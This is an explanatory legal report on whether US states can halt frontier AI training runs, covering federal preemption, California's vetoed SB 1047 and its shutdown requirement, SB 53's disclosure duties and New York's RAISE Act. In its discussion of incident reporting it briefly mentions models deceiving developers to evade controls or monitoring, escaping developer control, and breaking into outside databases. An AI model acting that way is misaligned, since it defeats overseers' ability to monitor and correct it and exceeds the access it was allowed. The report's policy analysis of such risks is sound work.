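# State authority to halt AI training and federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

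## What stopping a training run means, and how states and Washington share power

State authority to halt AI training is a US state's legal power to make a company stop the computation that produces a new AI model. Washington could take that power away mainly through federal preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law. Both became practical questions in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2026, plaintiffs asked state courts to stop AI development altogether, while the President and members of Congress worked to override state AI laws.

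### What a training run is, and how one stops

A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model, lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips. The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Each step of the run feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. A run often repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and state laws usually identify them by the computation they use and their annual revenue.

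Deployment follows training, when the developer runs the trained model to answer customers' requests or to do the developer's own work. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, and copies of one model can run in many data centres at once. An order that stops only training therefore blocks the next model but leaves current ones on sale. Training and deployment are harder to distinguish late in training, when many models practise tasks by writing and running code in software environments and are rewarded for success. A model can do things in the world before it is released, which is the usual reason for regulating training instead of waiting for the product.

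Stopping a training run is technically easy. Failures are common in a cluster of thousands of chips, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's parameters, the internal state of the training program and its place in the data. After a crash, they resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. A company under a legal order to stop would likewise save a checkpoint, stop the job and keep the file.

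A training halt (any legally binding stop to a run, temporary or permanent) delays the developer, leaves its chips idle and may erase its lead over a rival, but it does not destroy the model. A judge can order a month's pause and then lift it. But because the checkpoint survives, the company can copy the file to a data centre in another state and resume training there, unless the order forbids it. It can also use the half-trained model, since a checkpoint is a working but less capable model.

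Most state laws use a compute threshold to define which training runs they cover. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as 10^26, above which the law applies to a model. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after five million seconds, or about 58 days. The developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities, and a regulator can check the calculation against the size of the data centre.

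*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and recommends using it as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger scrutiny and some precautionary measures, and estimates of capability and risk would then help decide whether the project may go ahead. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms get more out of the same computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses when and how to update the threshold, as well as possible substitutes such as capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for algorithmic progress.

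A flat ban above 10^26 would base a high-stakes decision on the threshold alone, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against. This is a policy objection, not a constitutional one. Courts mostly let legislatures draw crude lines, such as speed limits and drinking ages, but a developer challenging the ban as arbitrary would certainly quote the paper.

### Why a state needs no permission to forbid a danger

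The police power is a state's general authority to make laws for health, safety and welfare without a specific grant in the US Constitution. Congress has no such general authority, only the powers the Constitution lists. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people whatever powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. In the 2012 case on President Obama's health-insurance law, reproduced in Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "state governments do not need constitutional authorization to act" where no constitutional prohibition applies.

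Around 1870 the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal statute that punished the sale of dangerous illuminating oils. According to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Court read Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states as denying it any general power over trade within them, so the federal ban survived only in places such as the District of Columbia, where Congress has exclusive authority. A state legislature could have passed the same ban without relying on a specific grant of power in the U.S. Constitution.

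Congress could very probably regulate training runs today if it chose to. Its commerce power now reaches activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, and the Court has applied that rule even to a farmer's decision to grow wheat. Roberts refused to extend it to people who had not bought insurance, because they were not engaged in any activity, but training a model for a national market is an activity. Even so, the police power lets a state act without waiting for Congress to act first.

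A state needs no federal grant of power to act, but its officials, including the governor, permit offices and utility commissions, can act only on the grounds that the state's constitution, statutes or common law provide.

*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) remains the standard statement of the police power. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since 1897. Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the law under the police power. *Jacobson v Mass* excerpts the passage in which the Court described that power as "a power which the State did not surrender" on joining the Union.

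The trial court in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* excluded as immaterial all the facts Jacobson offered in his defence. According to the syllabus (the summary printed ahead of the opinion) of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1905 decision, the legislature, not the courts, determines in the first instance whether vaccination is the best way to prevent smallpox. A state that wanted to restrict training would rely heavily on that principle. Experts disagree about how dangerous large runs are, and on *Jacobson*'s reasoning a legislature may take one side of such a dispute without first proving it right in court.

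The case also limits state power, however. A state's measure must give way where it conflicts with a power that the federal government is validly exercising, and it may not infringe constitutional rights. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) gives the Bill of Rights and the Commerce Clause as examples of provisions a state must respect. Courts may also intervene when regulations are "so arbitrary and oppressive in particular cases" as to require it, according to a passage quoted in the Curry TB Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023). Under the same passage, courts presume that the legislature intended exceptions that would avoid such results. A judge might therefore read an exception into a broad ban on training for a run that plainly threatens nobody, and leave the rest of the ban in force.

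The syllabus also describes the police power as covering reasonable regulations of matters that are completely within the state's territory and do not affect the people of other states. Unlike vaccinating the residents of Cambridge, stopping a model that people in fifty states expect to use fits that description badly. A frontier developer would probably emphasize this part of *Jacobson* most.

### How federal law displaces state law

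The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, explains that courts treat the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" and look for it mainly in the text of the statute. If Congress has passed no law on a subject and no agency has regulated it under a statute, there is no federal law to preempt a state law on that subject.

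Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. The Supreme Court applied such a clause on 25 June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to a man who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer and argued that its label should have carried a warning. The federal pesticide statute forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning. The Court held by 7 to 2 that the clause barred the claim (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). It treated a duty that a jury enforces by awarding damages as a state "requirement", just as it would a statute.

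How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on its exact wording. Congress has forbidden states to make laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and the Court reads that phrase broadly. The railway safety statute displaces state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, which the Court reads more narrowly. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws left in force. The one in the pesticide statute lets states regulate the sale or use of a federally registered pesticide. On the face of the text, Missouri could restrict the use of Roundup but could not demand a cancer warning on the bottle. A federal statute can therefore stop a state from regulating the details of a product but still let it keep the product out.

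Field preemption does not require such a clause. It occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is one such field, and litigation over it provides the closest older precedent for a state halting a risky technology. California barred new nuclear plants unless a state agency found that there would be adequate means of storing and disposing of spent fuel. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law because the state's motive was economic, based on doubts that the plants would be profitable. If the motive had been radiation safety, federal law would have preempted it. In 2019 the Court also upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A majority declined to examine the state's motive because mining on private land was outside the federal regulator's jurisdiction.

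Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7 per cent oil alongside a state ban on selling those with less than 8 per cent. A state cannot defend its law by arguing that the seller could comply with both by not selling avocados; the Court rejected that "stop-selling" argument in a 2013 case about generic drugs. In the second, people can obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. In 2000 the Court blocked a claim that a carmaker was negligent for leaving out a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraints.

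Stricter state laws survive when federal law sets only a floor, but not when it sets a ceiling, as in the airbag case. Sharing the federal goal does not protect a state law from preemption. Massachusetts made that argument for its own sanctions on Burma in 2000 and lost, partly because the extra pressure upset a balance Congress had struck and weakened the President's position in diplomacy. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would abandon this obstacle reasoning because they consider it too loosely tied to statutory text, but theirs was a minority view when Adkins and colleagues wrote.

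One rule of interpretation, the presumption against preemption, favors the states. Under it, courts do not read a federal statute to displace the historic police powers of the states unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." But the Supreme Court applies the presumption inconsistently. Adkins and colleagues list a run of cases that found preemption without mentioning it, and a 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply where the statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have since dropped it in such cases. The Third Circuit has kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. In March 2026 the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), in a brief supporting Monsanto, still described the courts as confused on the point.

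For AI, the presumption against preemption probably helps a state most when Congress has regulated training but left the effect on state law unclear. The Supreme Court has declined to apply the presumption in fields with a long and significant federal presence, such as shipping. AI training has no such history, though a federal lawyer would point out that it has no long history of state regulation either. If Congress expressly preempts state AI laws, California may well not get the benefit of the presumption at all.

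### Four sample actions, and two kinds of moratorium

A state could try to stop a training run in several ways, and the legal limits bear on them differently. Four sample actions make the differences easier to see:

- A: The legislature passes a statute that forbids training runs above a compute threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, inside the state.
- B: The legislature passes a statute that requires frontier developers to be able to shut down training.
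- C: The attorney general sues for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, against a training run that the state considers unsafe.
- D: A state or local authority refuses a data centre its permit, or refuses it electricity.

Only action A halts training from the day it takes effect. Action B ensures that training can be stopped when someone with authority orders it, and a developer that saves checkpoints already has a good part of what it needs to do this. The harder question under B is who may give the order.

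Action C could rest on centuries-old law such as public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Relying on such general law may help it survive preemption. In a 2015 case about natural gas pipelines, the Supreme Court held that state antitrust claims fell outside the federally occupied field of interstate gas wholesaling because the antitrust law applied to all businesses, not just gas companies. But under the Roundup ruling, a claim based on general state law can still be preempted if an express preemption clause covers its subject. Action D regulates a building and its power supply and may never mention AI. The nuclear cases suggest that the state's reasons for Action D could matter, but only if Congress first occupies the field of AI safety as it occupied nuclear safety.

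People use "moratorium" for two nearly opposite things. One is a pause in AI development, which this report always calls a training halt. The other is a state-law moratorium, a temporary federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws. A state-law moratorium could make actions A and B unenforceable without slowing any AI training, and depending on its wording, it could also cover C and D.

Congress cannot impose a moratorium on state AI laws simply by ordering state legislatures to comply. Under a 2018 decision that Adkins and colleagues discuss, the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals, not states, so a preemption clause must give rights to private parties or impose restrictions on them. The Court treats the airline statute as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of state rules on prices and routes, even though it is worded like an order to the states. A moratorium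 modeled on that statute would have to give AI developers a comparable right. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws has a similar aim but does not rest on a new statute.

Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to the funds it offers them, as it did to push the drinking age up to 21. Roberts described a limit on this power in 2012, in a passage reproduced by Open Casebook. Under the health-insurance law, states that refused to expand Medicaid risked losing all their federal Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of most states' revenue. Roberts called that threat "a gun to the head", and the Court barred the federal government from carrying it out.

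## California's SB 1047: the shutdown requirement and the veto

SB 1047 was a full statutory version of action B. It would have required developers to have a way to shut down training before starting to train a model. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill gave state officials very little power to trigger a shutdown.

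### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The definition also included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

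The bill set these numbers for models that did not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold.

The bill's duties centred on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime, as well as other similarly grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

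### The capability to stop

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative the developer controlled. Derivatives included copies and versions combined with other software. Before beginning to train a covered model, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Stopping a training run requires little beyond the checkpoints that engineers already save, but shutting down every copy of a model that is serving customers from many data centres takes more preparation.

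The definition did not require the developer to delete its checkpoint. A model whose training was stopped halfway, at 5 × 10^25 operations, would not have crossed the threshold and arguably would not have been a covered model, so the developer could have claimed the right to use it.

The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The bill didn't set those conditions, so one company might have promised to stop if tests showed that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and another might have promised to stop "where appropriate". Other provisions made the vaguer promise risky. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check compliance, and the developer had to implement it as written. The developer also had to publish a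 redacted copy and send one to the attorney general, who could demand the full version. A developer that ignored its own trigger would have broken the law, which gave its lawyers a reason to keep the trigger as narrow as they could.

One sentence in the bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement mattered mainly for deployed models, because a hospital or power company may come to depend on a model already in use, but nobody depends on one still in training.

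The bill also required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' models. It defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run that customer's models. This duty added a check only when a developer rented computing power rather than using its own machines. The fine for a first violation was at most $50,000, tiny compared with the cost of a $100 million training run, and the bill did not specify when an operator had to carry out a shutdown.

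### Who could order a stop

Under the bill, the developer would write the conditions for a shutdown, judge whether they had been met and carry out the shutdown. If the developer misjudged them, no official could immediately overrule it.

The bill did contain one outright ban that took effect without any order. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also could not use such a model internally, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. Because of the training exception, a developer that discovered halfway through a run that its model was dangerous could not release the model but could, under this ban, continue training it.

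The bill would have let the attorney general sue over any violation and ask a court for an injunction. Whether the injunction affected a training run would have depended on the violation. If a company had begun training without the shutdown capability or the protocol that the bill required beforehand, a judge could naturally have barred it from training until it had both. That order would have halted training, but the company could have ended the halt by meeting the missing requirement.

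The attorney general would have found it much harder to stop a training run that seemed dangerous if the company had done all the required work. The state would have had to rely on the company's broader duty to take reasonable care to prevent covered models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of rival developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. These factors were not conclusive, but a company that met the industry's usual standard would have had a decent defence even if the whole industry was careless. A 58-day run, like the one in the earlier example, could also easily finish before trial, so the state would have needed a temporary injunction based on whatever evidence it had.

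The bill did give the attorney general ways to get that evidence. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state. A developer that failed to build the shutdown capability would have faced a civil penalty only if the failure caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10 per cent of the model's computing cost. The bill set no such condition on injunctions, so they would have been the state's main tool before anything had gone wrong.

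No official could have stopped a training run directly under SB 1047. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance drafted by the Government Operations Agency. Neither body could have issued licences or suspended a run, and the governor would have gained no new power. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a misconception that the bill licensed AI or banned it above a compute threshold, and the enrolled text supports the committee's reading. The bill would also have left other laws in force, so the state would have kept any power it already had to act against a dangerous activity.

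### How the amendments changed the state's role

Earlier versions of the bill went further than the final one. The marked-up April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) differs from the final text on nearly every point relevant to halting training.

| | April 2024 | June 2024, as the committee proposed to amend it | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a full shutdown reached | All copies and derivatives on machines in a person's custody, control or possession | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled |
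| Starting a run despite unreasonable risk | Developers had to "refrain" | No specific duty to refrain | No specific duty to refrain |
| Court orders named in the bill | Injunction and deletion of the model, only in response to harm or an imminent risk; full shutdown | The same orders, with a similar condition | Injunction and any other appropriate relief, with no such condition |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a new board | The board, with no division |

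For a state that wants to halt training, the biggest loss was the developer's duty to refrain from starting it. The April version of the bill barred a developer from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. In June the committee worried that "refrain" might only require a company to try its best. It replaced the duty with a flat prohibition for release, but deleted it for training. A likely reason is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce, a leading opponent, had made a similar complaint about an exemption that developers had to claim before training, and the committee removed that exemption too.

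The Frontier Model Division could not have ordered a halt, but it would have had a role in an emergency. Under the April text, it would have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one. Summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that a later version removed the division, sent developers' reports to the attorney general and gave the rule-making to the Government Operations Agency. The state could still have sued, but it would have lost the only office assigned to advise the governor on how to deal with a model during an emergency.

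According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, many of the last changes to the bill came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, including much of what the Assembly's Appropriations Committee adopted in August. Those amendments were in keeping with a letter in which Anthropic had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

The final text narrowed some of the court's powers and widened others. It no longer listed deletion of the model, the one remedy that a developer cannot undo by going back to a checkpoint. A judge might still have ordered deletion as "other relief", but the attorney general would have had a harder time arguing for it. The April and June drafts had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, and the final text dropped that condition. The ban on use grew to cover a developer's own internal use as well as commercial or public use,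 but it now applied only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause critical harm, rather than the earlier "can".

### The main objections and the replies

The loudest complaint about the shutdown requirement concerned open-weight models. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would make such releases legally impossible or too risky. The requirement covered only models "controlled by a developer", which answers the claim of legal impossibility. The committee explained that companies could build the shutdown capability into the hardware, so downloaded models would contain no kill switch. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the sponsors' reply to critics, added that a developer could publish a covered model after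 testing it for safety. The reply still concedes a practical problem. A shutdown under the bill could not have reached a dangerous model once its parameters were public, so the only protection was to stop the release beforehand.

Opponents also complained that the bill was vague, and the phrase "unreasonable risk" sets no numerical threshold. Supporters could reply that courts routinely apply such standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed the existing Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care". The final text moved closer to that rule by replacing a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. The supporters' reply is a good one where a court awards damages after an accident, because the judge can look at what happened. It is weaker where the attorney general wants to stop a training run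 before any accident, because the judge would have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is unreasonable with no earlier cases to go by.

Critics called the compute threshold a poor measure of danger, and the committee partly agreed. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. It was more concerned about fine-tuning, because a person could plausibly make a safe model unsafe with far less computation than any threshold in the bill. The committee estimated that about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the original training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 13 trillion tokens. The committee responded by letting regulators update the compute thresholds, but regulators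 could not go below the $100 million floor. A dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

Finally, critics held that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. The Chamber of Commerce warned of inconsistencies with federal regulation. The drafters responded with a clause under which the bill did not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, which only restates the Supremacy Clause. A more useful provision exempted developers from duties that strictly conflicted with their contracts with federal bodies, so a company training a model for the Pentagon could have been excused from a duty that its contract made impossible to meet. Neither provision addresses the separate interstate commerce argument that California would be regulating the whole country's AI industry.

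### Supporters, opponents and votes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In June the committee's list of supporters also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if the legislature amended the bill. The Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" and argued that it wrote into law commitments that large AI companies had already made.

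AI companies split over the bill. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill would drive talent out of California. On the same day, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain. Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

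The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, probably a count from before absent members added their votes.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first to the size threshold. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller and specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The $100 million floor made this objection to the bill's design somewhat persuasive. But it is an odd reason for having no law at all, because legislators can extend a bill that covers too few dangerous models.

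His second reason, almost the opposite of the first, was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This was also an objection to the bill's design, and it fits deployment far better than training, because a general-purpose model still in training is not yet used in any setting. A law that applies only after a model is in use cannot stop a training run, so a legislature that accepted this reasoning would have to give up on regulating training as such.

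Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a bill without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and of his own agencies as the better model. His demand for evidence reflected a concern for the state's AI industry. He opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

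None of these reasons concerned the state's authority, which Newsom raised only to defend. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He never mentioned the shutdown requirement. A later governor could sign such a requirement without contradicting the position on state authority in his veto message, but would have to answer its objections to the threshold and the evidence.

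The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's final vote on the bill had exceeded that threshold, but the Assembly's had reached only 48 of the 54 votes needed. A joint rule gave lawmakers 60 days, excluding joint recess, to take up the veto (California State Assembly, 2024). They let it stand, and exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

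## SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state laws: what they let a state do

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives California new information about frontier models but no new power to stop anyone from training one. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which start to apply on 1 January 2027, copy most of its definitions and duties. In June 2025, the New York legislature came closer to letting the state intervene when it voted to ban the release of some dangerous models, but an amendment removed the ban.

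### What the expert report contributed

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose experts published their final report in June 2025. The group used empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarises the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it in July to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

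The group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets developers, who have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. This partly meets Newsom's demand for evidence, but the law does not provide for halting a training run if the evidence is alarming.

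### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million cost floor. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

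The law addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition expressly includes risk from developing a model, so it covers training, although few of the law's duties apply to it.

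Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security for unreleased parameters and its handling of risks from internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must explain how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, but it need not explain how it decides whether to start or continue training. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

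Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

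- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

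Only the deception category covers warning signs, since the others all require harm. Ziosi notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A break-in like that would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused one of the listed harms or the model deceived its developer in the process. According to the Carnegie report, California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

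Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also issue an injunction to protect the employee, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

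But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster and happens to see a frightening test result probably does not qualify. California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report a violation of law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

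Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. Because these penalties apply only to large developers, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold and fail to report an incident without penalty under the act.

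### What California left out

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model or to say when it would do so. The legislature also dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the duty of reasonable care and the yearly outside audits. Operators of computing clusters have no duty under SB 53 to identify customers or cut them off. SB 1047 would have expressly let the attorney general demand the unredacted safety plan and ask for an injunction, but SB 53 does not. For a model trained from scratch, SB 1047's cap on a first penalty would have been at least $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

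A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied. Wiener said in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

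There is a decent case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure also gives a state evidence to use in court. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so California can still bring action C, the suit for an injunction against an unsafe training run, and support it with the company's published thresholds.

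The attorney general could also try to enforce a framework through California's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to violate its framework, so a court might order the company to follow it, including any promise to pause training. The company would answer that the legislature considered an injunction clause in 2024 and chose a $1 million penalty instead. That objection is serious, but the state could point to the clause preserving other remedies.

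SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city therefore could not pass an ordinance denying permits to data centres that train models it considers dangerous. It could still refuse a permit under action D because of noise, water use or strain on the grid. This restriction does not bind state bodies such as the utility commission.

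### New York's ban on dangerous deployment

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model. It would not have applied to a company training its first frontier model until that training was finished.

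The bill's central rule barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model but exempted training and evaluation. New York could therefore have used the rule to keep a finished model off the market, but not to stop the training run that produced it.

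Even so, the state would have had much stronger enforcement powers. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, along with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could well have had to report a model that broke into an outside database during a training run, even if nobody was hurt.

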